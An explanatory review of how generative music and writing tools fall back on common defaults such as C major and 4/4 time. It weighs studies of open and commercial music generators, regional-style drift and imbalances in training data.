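# Why generative AI falls back on common defaults in creative work, and whether interface design can counteract it

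## What it means for AI to fall back on defaults

When a request for music, text or images leaves something open, generative AI systems tend to fill it in with the most familiar option. Sometimes they also replace what the user did ask for with something more familiar. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?*, interviewed a freelance songwriter who had asked an AI music tool for a groove in 7/8, a rhythm of uneven beats, because he wanted its dance-like push. The tool returned the even four-beat bars of ordinary pop, which he described as "like the machine thought I was making a mistake". A composition student in the same study asked for a gentle, slightly unstable piano phrase and got slow broken chords in C major. When she tried "fragile" and "wavering", she got the same safe chords again.

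In the strict sense, a default is what a system produces for a feature that the request leaves open. C major was a default in this sense because the student had not mentioned a key. The songwriter had named his metre, but the tool replaced it with the usual one. Both cases are recollections from interviews, and the tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that is old by late 2026 standards. They show that such things happen but are weak evidence of how often.

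### The musical terms

Music usually has a regular pulse, called the beat. Tempo is the speed of the beat, measured in beats per minute. Metre groups beats into a repeating unit called the bar, and the first beat of each bar is the downbeat. A 4/4 bar has four beats of equal length. A 7/8 bar has seven short notes, called eighth notes, which players often group 2+2+3. *Asymmetrical Meters*, a textbook chapter from Baylor University, counts such a bar as three beats, one longer than the other two, though people still call it a seven-beat rhythm after its eighth notes. This rhythm is very close to 4/4, because adding one eighth note to the long beat makes the bar 2+2+4, which fits four even beats and no longer sounds uneven.

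A key is a family of notes with one of them as its home, the note on which a melody tends to come to rest. Western music has 24 keys, one major and one minor for each of twelve possible home notes. Listeners in that tradition tend to hear major keys as bright and minor keys as sad. The standard Western chord, the triad, has three notes, and the middle one makes it major or minor. An open fifth leaves out the middle note, so it is neither major nor minor and sounds hollow and spacious. Hu and colleagues interviewed experienced musicians who wanted open fifths for Cantonese opera and local festival music, but the tool kept adding the middle note to make triads.

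### From a body of examples to one output

Early composing software followed rules written by its programmers, such as which chord may follow which. Developers of current systems instead train a neural network on an enormous collection of finished works. In *Reductive, Exclusionary, Normalising*, Morreale, Martinez-Ramirez and colleagues (2025) argue that these newer systems are more constrained than they seem. They still cannot generate the full theoretical space of musical possibilities, and unquestioned assumptions about music still affect them.

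Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until it predicts the examples well. The trained network gives a probability distribution over outputs, so for a given request some are likely, others rare, and others close to impossible. Some music models produce sound in order, with each slice depending on the slices before it, while others start from noise and refine the whole piece over many steps. Both kinds draw one output from the distribution, which engineers call sampling. Before release, developers often post-train a model using chosen examples, people's preferences between outputs, or automatic rewards, which shifts probability towards whatever scored well.

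Suppose 90% of the songs in a model's training data are in 4/4. If a request does not mention metre, a model that reproduced those proportions would choose it 90% of the time. Post-training might raise that to 97% if raters slightly preferred the 4/4 songs. If the program always took the most probable metre, the share would be 100%, even though the model had learned the others. A default can therefore reflect the data or exaggerate it. There is some sign of exaggeration in writing. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the variety of language models' output, cites a finding that essays people wrote with "aligned" (post-trained) models varied less in meaning than essays they wrote with base models, which have had no post-training.

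A request changes the odds, and different people send different requests. Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026), in *MADlibs*, an analysis of three text-to-music models, express the resulting mix of music as an average, which in simplified form is

p(y) = Σ p(y | t) × q(t)

Here t is a request, q(t) is its share of all requests, and p(y | t) is the probability that the model outputs y in response. The sum runs over all requests. The mix of outputs can be narrow because people ask for similar things or because the model gives similar music for different requests. To see how much the wording matters, Keating and colleagues produced prompts in five ways, from an empty line repeated 10,000 times to 10,000 distinct descriptions. The choice of model affected the musical features more than the way of prompting did. However, a program assembled most of those prompts from musical vocabulary, so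 they test the models well but are a poorer guide to what real users type.

### Four kinds of sameness

Complaints that AI work all sounds alike can refer to four different things, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

A common default is a single feature that recurs across outputs, such as the key of C major when people request a gentle piano piece. Repetition by one model concerns the whole work. A hundred gentle piano pieces from the same model might share a key but differ in melody, tempo and mood, or they might be nearly identical. Similarity between models means that several companies' products produce much the same music for the same request. Similarity among the works of many users concerns what people release after they choose from the output, edit it and mix it with their own material.

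A model's outputs can be repetitive without resembling those of other models. Keating and colleagues found that each of the three music models they studied kept returning to its own range of tempos, instruments and harmonies, a "default musical regime". ACE-Step, for example, seldom produced synthesizers or electric guitars, which were common in the output of the other two. A user may therefore get more variety by switching music models. Switching language models helps less, since earlier studies that *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) draws on found homogeneous outputs both within single models and across different ones. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) concentrates on repetition within a model, partly because reducing it may also make different models' outputs less alike. That is plausible, but it would not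 work if every model gained the same few new options.

What users release also depends on their own choices. Heavy editing may remove most of a model's repetition from the finished work, but even a varied model will yield similar songs if users all choose the safest of ten suggestions.

### How every story can improve while the set narrows

Homogenisation is a loss of variety across a set of works, and it can happen while each work gets better. In the invented example below, four writers each write one story alone and then another with an AI assistant that suggests the same narrator and ending to everyone. A reader rates each story out of ten.

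| Writer | Story alone | Rating | Story with the assistant | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lighthouse, told in letters, ends in a drowning | 5 | Lighthouse, told by the hero, ends in a reconciliation | 7 |
| B | Bus depot, told by a child, ends in a wedding | 6 | Bus depot, told by the hero, ends in a reconciliation | 7 |
| C | Orchard, told as a court transcript, ends in an arrest | 4 | Orchard, told by the hero, ends in a reconciliation | 6 |
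| D | Hospital, told by a gossip, ends in a departure | 7 | Hospital, told by the hero, ends in a reconciliation | 8 |

Every rating goes up, and the average rises from 5.5 to 7. Without the assistant, the stories in each of the six possible pairs differ in setting, narration and ending. With it, they differ only in setting, so the average number of differing features falls from 3 to 1. Someone who reads only one story could not notice this loss of variety.

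The same split appears when an assistant supplies ideas. Suppose four writers each think of three plots, all different across the group, and an assistant then gives everyone the same six plots to use instead. Individual diversity, the variety within one person's work, doubles from three plots to six, while collective diversity, the variety across many people's work, halves from twelve to six. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an idea-generation experiment with a similar result. People who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas grew more alike, apparently because the model had proposed similar ideas to different users. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) likewise interprets the research so far as pointing to a gap between how creative one product is and how diverse many people's products are.

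Writer C has an incentive to keep using the assistant, since the rating rose from 4 to 6 and the loss of variety falls on the readers of all four stories. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) analyses such incentives and concludes that homogenisation may spread even where people know it harms the group. The harm can extend beyond taste, because groups that solve problems together draw on independently produced solutions, and early agreement leaves them fewer to consider.

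### When a default is a fault

Human music also favours a few keys and metres. According to Gizmodo's *A Chart Of The Most Commonly Used Keys*, an analyst at Spotify found that more than a third of over 30 million songs were in G, C, D or A major; an even spread over 24 keys would put a sixth of them there. G major alone had 10.7 per cent, Digital Trends reported. Metre varies even less, so a generator that uses 4/4 when the user hasn't mentioned metre is doing what most songwriters do. MusicRadar's *How to have a number one song in 2022* counted only 13 chart-toppers since the turn of the century that departed from 4/4. In *MUB*, Liu and Tao (2026) assembled 500 annotated recordings to test music-understanding models, and 492 were in 4/4, so a program that always answered "4/4" would be right 98.4 per cent of the time. Their collection is not a random sample, and nobody has independently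 checked its labels, but it agrees with the charts.

Listeners have rhythmic defaults too. In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) played random three-click rhythms to 39 groups of people in 15 countries. Participants tapped along, and the tapping became the next rhythm, for five rounds. In every group the rhythms drifted towards simple whole-number ratios, but which ratios depended on local music. The pattern 2:2:3, found in the songwriter's kind of groove, was stronger among traditional musicians in Bulgaria, Turkey and Botswana than in most other groups. *Modeling enculturated bias in entrainment to rhythmic patterns* reproduces the contrast with a computer model of listening. The version for German music tended to assign rhythms near 2:2:3 to the neighbouring 1:1:2, much like the flattening into four that the songwriter ran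 into. The version for Turkish music gave 2:2:3 more weight.

People's defaults therefore differ from place to place, whereas a popular AI model has the same defaults for everyone who uses it. However, Jacoby and colleagues also found that university students and online participants in different countries resembled one another, and Americans, more closely than other groups did, plausibly because of global media. Evidence that music is converging therefore does not by itself show that AI music generators are the cause.

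Defaults also save effort. A video producer who needs thirty seconds of background music does not want to answer questions about key and metre, and a random choice among all possibilities would suit almost nobody. Users also want some features to be consistent. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) collected about 15,000 judgments of AI-made designs and videos from working professionals. The professionals agreed more on whether an output followed the request than on whether it looked good. The paper concludes that models should be consistent where professionals share a standard, such as legible text, and steerable where tastes differ.

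On this view, a default becomes a fault when the system narrows the human range or overrides an explicit wish. If two human songs in a hundred have an uneven metre but only one generated song in a thousand does, the generator produces such songs at a twentieth of the human rate. Detweiler, Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Redefining Relationships in Music*, warned early on that the volume of AI music could make such a reduction matter quickly. The 7/8 groove is an example of an overridden wish. A single case like this counts as a failure, even if the system's output as a whole is as varied as human music.

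### Interface safeguards and system-level safeguards

Designers can counteract defaults through the interface or the underlying system. An interface safeguard is a feature that helps users notice or resist defaults. Hu and colleagues, for instance, built a version of their music tool that lists the system's stated steps for turning a request into music and lets the user delete or rewrite them. A system-level safeguard changes the sampling, built-in prompts, training or data, and needs little or no effort from the user. Musicians have asked for both. In *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025), a user study of text-to-music models, one participant wanted training to "span a wide range of music styles", and the study recommends more input controls and output that people can edit.

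Interface changes and model changes have different weaknesses. A list of steps doesn't help someone who never reads it, and no on-screen control can produce a sound the model is unable to make. A change to the sampling reaches every user at once and could bring uneven metres into songs whose makers hadn't specified a metre, but the songwriter would gain little from a system that now gave him 5/4. Minority styles, the traditions and techniques that are rare in the training data or depart from mainstream convention, may need both enough examples for the model to learn them and a way for their practitioners to object when the output reverts to convention.

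How far interface design can counteract AI defaults without changes to sampling, training or data depends on whether it can preserve minority styles and keep work varied across many users, as well as satisfy the individual user.

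## Which keys, metres and instruments music generators favour

To find out whether a music generator produces a narrower range of music than people do, researchers have to generate thousands of pieces and compare them with human ones, feature by feature. Keating and colleagues did this with three models that anyone can download: MusicGen from 2023, DiffRhythm from 2025, and *ACE-Step 1.5*, which Gong, Song and colleagues introduced in February 2026.

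### How the study sampled the models

No list exists of everything people might reasonably ask a music generator for, so Keating and colleagues built five artificial lists of prompts. They drew on the Song Describer Dataset, which contains 1,106 written descriptions of human recordings.

Apart from the blank prompts (the repeated empty line), the simplest were keyword prompts, which combined one of four moods, one of four styles and one of four instruments, as in "tense lo-fi hip hop featuring acoustic guitar". This allows only 64 combinations. For template prompts, a program removed the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from short descriptions, kept the 500 most common patterns and filled the gaps with other musical words. Grammar prompts were looser. The program counted how often each sequence of parts of speech occurred and drew new sequences in those proportions. For dependency prompts,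 it also tracked where each word stood in relation to the main noun or verb.

Each model received 10,000 prompts of each kind, for a total of 150,000 clips. The clips were instrumental and lasted 90 seconds, except for MusicGen's, which are limited to 30. Programs estimated each clip's key, beats, instruments and loudness. For comparison, the researchers used 10,000 human tracks from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of freely licensed music, and the roughly 700 recordings on which the written descriptions were based.

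Jamendo is an imperfect stand-in for human music. Keating and colleagues consider it a cautious choice because they expect commercial music to be more varied, which would make a model's output look even narrower by comparison. They did not measure this, and for metre the opposite may be true, since so few chart number ones depart from 4/4. Jamendo may also differ from the models' training data. MusicGen's developers trained it on stock-music catalogues and Meta's own collections, as Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) note in *MUSEBENCH*, a benchmark for programs that detect AI music. A gap between MusicGen and Jamendo could therefore mean either that the model amplifies patterns in its training data or that it accurately reproduces a narrower catalogue.

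### Whether the model or the prompt matters more

Keating and colleagues needed a number for how far apart two sets of clips are. For features that come in categories, such as key, they used the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of the two sets that are in key k, and the sum runs over all keys. If half of one set is in C major and half in G major, while the other set is entirely in C major, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. In other words, half of the clips in one set would have to change key for the sets to match. For features on a numerical scale, such as variation in loudness, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

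KS(P, Q) = max |F(x) − G(x)|

F(x) and G(x) are the shares of the two sets that fall at or below x, and the distance is the largest gap between these shares at any x. Both distances range from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap.

For each feature, the researchers compared the three models under each of five prompting strategies, which gave 15 distances (three pairs per strategy). They then compared the five strategies within each model, which gave 30 distances (ten pairs per model). Dividing the second group by the first gives a ratio, which is below 1 if changing the prompts moved the music less than changing the model did. The table shows the ratio for the median feature, with three ways of summarising the distances.

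| Distances summarised by | Ratio without blank prompts | Ratio with blank prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Maximum | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Without the blank prompts, changing the prompting strategy typically moved the output about a quarter as far as changing the model. The differences were consistent enough across features to be statistically significant in all six comparisons. In the bottom row, with blank prompts included, the largest effect of prompting nearly matched the largest gap between models. Blank prompts changed MusicGen's output most clearly.

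These ratios compare large batches of prompts, not individual requests. Suppose a third of the prompts in each of two strategies mention a piano, and the model includes a piano exactly when the prompt mentions one. Both batches would then contain the same share of piano pieces, and the distance between them would be zero, even though the prompts completely controlled the instrument. The study is therefore good evidence that more varied wording does not by itself produce more varied music, but much weaker evidence for Keating and colleagues' larger conclusion that careful prompting may have little creative effect.

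### Favourite keys

All three models tended to produce C major and G major more often than the Jamendo musicians did, and ACE-Step almost never used certain keys under any strategy. The share of G major hardly depended on the prompts and was about the same with 64 keyword combinations as with thousands of distinct descriptions. Human musicians also favour C major and G major, so the models exaggerate an existing preference.

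Some of this could be detector error. S-KEY, the program that estimated the keys, learned without human labels. *Deployment-constrained key estimation with a DSP-guided transformer reranker* (2026) explains that S-KEY's training relies on the fact that shifting a recording up by some number of semitones (the smallest steps on a piano) must shift its key by the same number. Key detectors make some mistakes more readily than others. C major and A minor contain the same notes and differ only in which one is home, so *End-to-End Musical Key Estimation Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2017) scores confusing them as a milder error than naming an unrelated key, giving it 0.3 of a point.

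If S-KEY often took A minor for C major, it would inflate the C major count for both human and generated music, and most of the error would cancel in the comparison. The comparison would be misleading only if S-KEY made more errors, or different ones, on generated audio. ACE-Step's missing keys are less likely to come from the detector, because a program that learned from shifted copies has no obvious reason to miss particular keys. ACE-Step's developer, Gong, describes a similar pattern in *ACE-Step 1.5 Ultimate Guide (Must Read)*, advising users that C, G and D major and A and E minor are stable, while the model may ignore or shift a request for a rare key.

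The distribution of notes within a piece was not concentrated in the same way. Keating and colleagues measured how strongly each of the twelve notes sounded over a whole clip and computed

concentration = 1 − H / log 12, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of note i. The result is 0 when all twelve notes are equally strong and 1 when only one sounds. ACE-Step and MusicGen clips were closer to 0 than Jamendo tracks, so although they favoured a few keys, they spread their sound more evenly over the notes. Drums may be part of the reason, though the study did not test this. A drum hit puts energy into many notes at once, and the generators used drums more.

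### Metre, and how it depends on style

Metre is harder to detect than key. Keating and colleagues estimated it from the beat grouping, the number of beats between detected downbeats, using a program called Beat This. Kihlborg, Holzapfel and Schlüter (2026), in *Explore This! Beat and Downbeat Tracking From a Learned Tatum Grid*, tested that program against human annotations. It scored 78.9 out of 100 for following downbeats consistently on pieces that stay in four, 54.4 on pieces that keep to another grouping and 36.4 on pieces that change. About 85% of its training pieces were in 4/4, so the program itself is biased towards that metre. Trackers also confuse 4/4 with 2/4, according to *Skip That Beat* (2025), though this is a mild error because the two sound alike. A count based on such a program could easily miss some of the uneven metres in both human and generated music.

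*Music Circuit* (Yu, Ma and Xia, 2026) studied YuE2, an open model that writes a melody as a score in text notation before it produces any sound. The first lines of each score state the metre, tempo and key, so nobody has to infer them from audio. The researchers gave YuE2 each of 69 short lyrics once with each of five style descriptions and once with none. In the table, 2/4 has two beats to the bar, and 6/8 has six eighth notes in two groups of three, which gives a swaying rhythm.

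| Style requested | 4/4 | 2/4 | 6/8 | Minor keys | Most frequent key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 11 | 0 | 54% | G minor (11) |
| Contemporary pop | 56 | 13 | 0 | 9% | F major (14) |
| Metal rock | 40 | 29 | 0 | 100% | D♯ minor (51) |
| Classic funk | 66 | 3 | 0 | 96% | G minor (21) |
| Electric blues | 34 | 0 | 35 | 100% | G minor (59) |
| Country | 57 | 12 | 0 | 1% | G major (20) |

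With no style named, 81% of the scores were in 4/4 and none were in 6/8, but when electric blues was requested, about half were in 6/8. The default therefore depends on both the model and the style, which a single figure for how often the model writes 4/4 would hide. Notation may explain part of the even split in blues. Kihlborg and colleagues point out that listeners can hear some 12/8 pieces as 4/4 and the other way round, and a rolling blues rhythm can be ambiguous in the same way. All 345 scores with a named style were in 4/4, 2/4 or 6/8, with no waltzes and nothing in 7/8. Explicitly requesting another metre may not help either. When *Beyond Prompted Agreement* (2026) tested instructions to write in three on LeVo2, a different generator, the output mostly stayed in four.

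Naming a style also narrowed the choice of key. The most frequent key accounted for 16% of the scores with no named style, 74% of the metal scores and 86% of the blues scores, so a user who asks for blues replaces the general default with a narrower one.

Some of that uniformity comes from how Yu and colleagues chose the songs. They kept a lyric only if two AI judges recognised the intended style in all five versions, which left 69 of 128 lyrics and probably removed unusual songs. But filtering does not explain all of it. They later generated 30 new scores per style and kept them all. With the style prompt, 93% of the metal scores were in D♯ minor and every blues score was in G minor.

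The figures for key in songs without a style are less reliable, because they depend on the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. With one seed, 12 of 14 scores came out in C major. With another, E♭ and B♭ were more common. The 69 scores in the table came from a third. Testing only the first seed would have suggested a strong preference for C major that the model does not have in general. YuE2 writes the metre in the same opening lines as the key, so the 81% for 4/4 could also change with the seed.

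These choices affect how the songs sound. For 54 of the lyrics, Yu and colleagues replaced only the score and gave the later stages no style description. CLAP, a network that measures how well audio matches a text, recognised the intended style in 115 of 216 songs in metal, funk, blues and country, compared with six when the scores were written for no particular style. The new scores had different melodies as well as different keys and metres, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

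### Piano, drums and bass

Piano, drums and bass guitar made up a larger share of the instruments in generated music than in Jamendo. The generated pieces also had fewer instruments. Keating and colleagues found that pieces as sparse as the sparsest 5% of human recordings in the Song Describer Dataset were more than two and a half times as common in each model's output as in those recordings overall. Two of the three models also produced fewer pieces with very many instruments. Yu and colleagues found that YuE2's songs were mostly acoustic guitar and piano when the request named no style.

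The instrument counts come from Music Flamingo, a model that takes audio and answers questions about it in text, and it makes many mistakes. *Symphony of Bias* (2026) tested it on one instrument at a time, with a list of 22 to choose from, and it was right a little over 71% of the time. Identifying the instruments in a full band should be harder. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) found that such models identify most of the instruments present but add others that are not. *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models* (2026) also found that models name absent instruments, between one and two and a half per clip, but the six it tested identified only 27% to 50% of those present.

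Keating and colleagues also ran Music Flamingo on the human tracks, so a constant tendency to add piano to the labels would affect both sides. But if the program labels unclear sounds as piano, drums and bass, and synthetic instruments are less clear than recorded ones, this would produce the difference that the study reports. No human listeners checked the labels. The generators' preference for ordinary band instruments is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

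### Loudness, silence and tempo

Loudness is easier to measure because a program can compute it directly from the sound wave. Keating and colleagues calculated how much the loudness varied within each piece. The amount of variation was more similar across generated pieces than across Jamendo tracks, for all three models and all five strategies. Some Jamendo tracks also had larger swings in loudness than any generated clip, except for some that MusicGen made from blank prompts. Short clips leave less room for loudness to build slowly, which may account for some of the difference, particularly for MusicGen, whose clips last 30 seconds.

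The pattern is different for silence. The researchers counted a moment as silent if the average signal over 30 milliseconds fell below a fixed, very low threshold. Some silence appeared in 7.2% of Jamendo tracks, 9.1% of ACE-Step clips and 8.4% of DiffRhythm clips. The longest silence in each track averaged 309 milliseconds for DiffRhythm and 135 for Jamendo. Only 0.3% of MusicGen's clips contained silence, too few for their shorter length to be the whole explanation. The test does not distinguish a deliberate rest from a gap where the music has run out, so the higher figures for ACE-Step and DiffRhythm do not necessarily mean that their silences are more expressive.

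The models also did not converge on one tempo. Their tempos varied at least as widely as those of the human recordings, and MusicGen's were more evenly spread. However, the study used an unusual measure of tempo, the number of downbeats per minute with only the remainder kept after division by 60. A 4/4 piece at 120 beats per minute has 30 downbeats per minute and stays at 30, but a piece with 70 downbeats per minute becomes 10 and is grouped with very slow pieces. Errors in finding the downbeats would scatter the values further. The result is evidence against the claim that generators make everything at the same tempo, but it is too rough to show that they match the human range.

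### How similar whole pieces are

Two pieces can share a key and a band and still be quite different, so Keating and colleagues also compared whole clips. CLAP turns each clip into a long list of numbers, in such a way that clips which sound alike get similar lists. For two clips with lists u and v, the cosine distance is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers averaged it over pairs of clips from the same source. They also used CLAP to score how well each clip matched its prompt, with higher scores meaning closer matches.

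| Source | Average distance between clips | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 0.61 | – |
| DiffRhythm (2025) | 0.52 | 0.216 |
| MusicGen (2023) | 0.42 | 0.163 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 (2026) | 0.33 | 0.245 |

The output of all three models varied less than the human recordings. ACE-Step, the newest, followed its prompts best and varied least, which Keating and colleagues describe as a troubling trend towards narrower output. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and these three do not show a consistent one. DiffRhythm is newer than MusicGen and followed prompts better, yet its output was more varied, so following prompts better evidently does not have to reduce variety.

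The human figure may be somewhat too high for a fair comparison. Some of the human recordings include singing, while all the generated clips were instrumental, and a mixture of songs and instrumentals varies more. The models' averages also pool all the prompting methods, including keyword prompts that repeat the same 64 requests. Neither problem explains why ACE-Step's clips were so much more alike than DiffRhythm's, since both models received the same kinds of prompts and produced only instrumentals.

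### Settings and software

Keating and colleagues left every model on its standard settings, as most users would, and did not vary controls such as temperature, which sets how random the sampling is. A key that never appeared in 50,000 ACE-Step clips might therefore still appear at a higher temperature or when a user asks for it in the right way.

In ACE-Step, a preference for C major could arise in either of two models. According to Gong's guide, an optional planning model reads the user's description and fills in any tempo, key or metre the user has left open, and a second model turns the plan into sound. Users can switch the planner off, or set the key and metre themselves. Gong describes 4/4 as the most reliable metre and warns that results for 5/4 and 7/8 vary with the style.

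Other companies' software can add more defaults. The documentation for DiffSynth-Studio's *ACE Step*, a package for running the model, lists preset values of B minor, 100 beats per minute and a time signature of "4". A user who leaves those fields unchanged requests B minor every time, although the developer's guide does not list it among the stable keys. A programmer can change a default like this in one line, without retraining the model.

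### Commercial systems

There is much less evidence on commercial services such as Suno and Udio, which millions of people use to make music. Keating and colleagues wanted to include Google's Lyria, but limits on automated requests prevented them from testing it at scale. There is no known comparable count of keys, metres or instruments in the output of current Suno, Udio or Lyria versions. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) analysed users' prompts and lyrics on Suno and Udio from May to October 2024, but not the keys and metres of the resulting music. On genre, *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) found that Suno's opera and ghazal (a South Asian song form) drifted towards pop.

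Liu and colleagues' public collection already provides the material for a proper count. It contains music from Suno, Udio and Lyria RealTime, along with nearly 20,000 human tracks, and they wrote the prompts so that the generated music would match the human tracks in style. That makes it a better basis for comparison than Jamendo was for the three open models. Researchers could run the same key and beat detectors over it, but they would have to check a sample by ear, especially for uneven metres.

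## What happens to regional and minority musical styles

Counting keys and metres suits music built on Western ones, but much of the world's music isn't. Arabic music, for instance, uses melodic modes called maqamat (singular maqam), which can include notes that fall between those on a piano. *Bias beyond Borders* tested how well commercial generators handle this variety by comparing their songs with real ones from 79 countries.

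### A comparison across 79 countries

The researchers took profiles of about 9,300 artists from Wikipedia and MusicBrainz, an open music database, using at most 374 per country so that no country would dominate. Google's language model Gemini turned each profile into a short description of the artist's style and wrote new lyrics. Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion then made songs from these texts. The collection, GlobalDISCO, has about 73,000 generated tracks with lyrics in 147 languages, plus links to 93,000 real tracks. It leaves out artists who make only instrumental music. The real tracks are each artist's most viewed online, so the collection favours popular recordings.

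The comparison relies on the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD). A neural network turns each track into a list of numbers, as CLAP did for the open models' clips. FAD then compares two sets of tracks by the average and the spread of their numbers. If each list held a single number, the formula would be

FAD = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two sets, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, which measure spread. Suppose real ghazals average 10 with a spread of 3, and generated ones average 12 with a spread of 1. The distance is (10 − 12)² + (3 − 1)² = 8. Half of it comes from the generated songs sounding different on average and half from their being too alike, but the score alone does not show this split. The full formula applies the same comparison to hundreds of numbers and also accounts for how they vary together.

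Small sets of tracks inflate FAD, and some countries have as few as 75 generated tracks. The researchers also used the Kernel Audio Distance (KAD), which compares tracks pair by pair and depends less on the size of the sets. The gaps between regions were similar on both measures. The table gives KAD scores from one of the study's three networks for seven of its 13 regions. Lower scores mean the generated songs were closer to real songs from that region.

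| Region | Mureka | Suno | Udio | Riffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 8.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Western Europe | 11.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Latin America | 10.8 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 14.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Southern Asia | 15.7 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Northern Africa | 14.7 | 12.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15.5 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The distance scores for sub-Saharan Africa were 1.7 to 3 times those for Northern America, depending on the system. Nobody has matched these scores to listeners' judgments for each region, so a score three times as high doesn't mean the songs are a third as good.

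Geography is only part of the explanation, and a style's presence online may matter more. The systems did poorly on soukous, a Central African dance style, but also on Australian pub rock. They did worse on opera and classical music than on modern styles, while k-pop scored almost as well as the top mainstream genres.

### Drift towards pop and rock

A high score shows that the songs missed the requested genre, but not what they resembled instead. So for the six regional genres with the worst scores, the researchers measured how far the generated songs were from real songs in the requested genre and from real pop and rock. For five of the six, Mureka's songs were closer to pop and rock. Suno's opera and ghazal were closer to real pop than to real opera and ghazal. As with the 7/8 groove that came back in four, the generators replaced something the request had specified. The study reports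 a strong bias of this kind only for Mureka and Suno, which suggests that a generator can avoid it.

These six genres were the worst cases, so the result does not describe regional music in general. It also lacks a baseline for how close to pop the music would be without any drift. Pop is a broad category, and some real ghazals have pop arrangements, so a track that only modestly misses its genre could look as if it had turned into pop. This overlap would not explain the whole result, because real ghazals should still resemble one another more than they resemble pop. Human listeners confirmed the drift in some examples, but the researchers had picked those examples because they showed it.

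Gemini wrote the prompts, which is another possible source of error. In the one example the study prints, the description of a Turkish band lists Turkish folk, Sufi music, arabesque, Anatolian rock and "pop/rock", and then describes the voices and lyrics. It mentions no instrument, scale or rhythm. A system that produced pop-rock would be following part of the request. The results therefore show how the systems respond to short, generic descriptions, which many users probably write too. A ghazal singer who named the mode and the instruments might get a better result.

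The networks that measure the distances may share the generators' bias. In *Missing Melodies*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024) report that about two-thirds of the clips used to train PANNs, one of the three networks, contained guitar, piano or drums. Sitar, tabla, accordion and bagpipes together appeared in less than 3%. *Universal Music Representations?* (2025) tested five audio models on six collections of music from around the world and also found a Western bias, especially when the models had few labelled examples to learn from.

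Such a bias could make the scores too favourable or too harsh. A network that cannot distinguish a quarter-tone from neighbouring pitches would give a good score to a maqam song in Western tuning. It might also react mainly to sound quality and rate a polished new recording as far from an old one in the same style. Agreement between three networks is weaker evidence if all three were trained on similar music.

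The systems have also changed since the researchers used them between April and August 2025. For *Sounds Queer*, a study of how AI songs portray LGBTQIA people, Weber and McLeod (2026) generated 9,600 songs with the later Suno V5 and Mureka 7.5. The music matched the requested genre well, but all ten genres were mainstream, such as blues, disco and reggae. No known study has repeated the regional comparison with these or newer versions, so the current size of the gaps is uncertain.

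### Unequal data and missing labels

The most obvious cause is that developers have far more Western music to train on. Mehta and colleagues examined 152 papers that introduced music datasets, covering over a million hours of music. Where they could assign music to a region, Europe had about 6,100 hours, East Asia 2,800 and Africa 27.5. Europe, East Asia and America together made up 86%. Expanding a dataset by copying its contents can preserve such an imbalance. MusicBench expanded an earlier set of 5,000 clips to 37,000, but it remained 13.7% classical and only 2.6% Asian.

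The regional hours total only about 11,500, compared with 1.1 million hours sorted by genre, so the 86% figure describes a sample about 1% as large. The hours also do not predict the KAD scores well. East Asia has more than eight times as many hours as Latin America, yet all four commercial systems scored worse for East Asia in the table above. Their developers may have trained them on different collections. The survey is good evidence of an imbalance in research data, but it cannot explain a particular failure by Suno.

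The small number of hours with a known region is itself a problem. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Gets Heard?* that training data seldom records where music comes from, who plays it, on what instruments, or for what occasion. Without these details, a model may learn the sound of a wedding song from Rajasthan but not the words that describe it. It could produce something similar by chance, but a user who asked for that tradition would not get it.

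Genre labels can hide the same information. *Who Gets Heard?* contrasts catch-all labels such as "world" and "ethnic" with finely divided Western ones such as "melodic house". A model trained with one label for fifty traditions will tend to produce a blend of them, or the most common one, when given that label. Google's researchers gave a similar warning about their own generator in *Noise2Music* (2023), citing "Latin music", which covers many cultures and styles. They added that a sample may sound authentic to outsiders, because recognising the nuances takes trained ears. Ordinary listening tests could therefore miss the problem.

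Menus can narrow the choice further if they offer mainly English tags such as "cinematic" and "relaxing". All these explanations are plausible, but the paper supports them with interviews and argument rather than experiments. Training the same model twice, once with detailed labels and once with coarse ones, would show how much the labels matter.

### What notation leaves out

Some systems write notes instead of producing sound. Many use MIDI, a standard format in which every piano key has a number. For a note that vibrates f times per second, the number is

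n = 69 + 12 log₂(f / 440)

In MIDI, the D above middle C is number 62, E♭ is 63 and E is 64. The second note of maqam bayati on D lies halfway between E♭ and E, so its number would be 63.5. A model that can only write whole numbers has to choose 63 or 64. Either choice is off by a quarter-tone, the largest possible rounding error, and replaces a characteristic note of the mode with an ordinary Western one.

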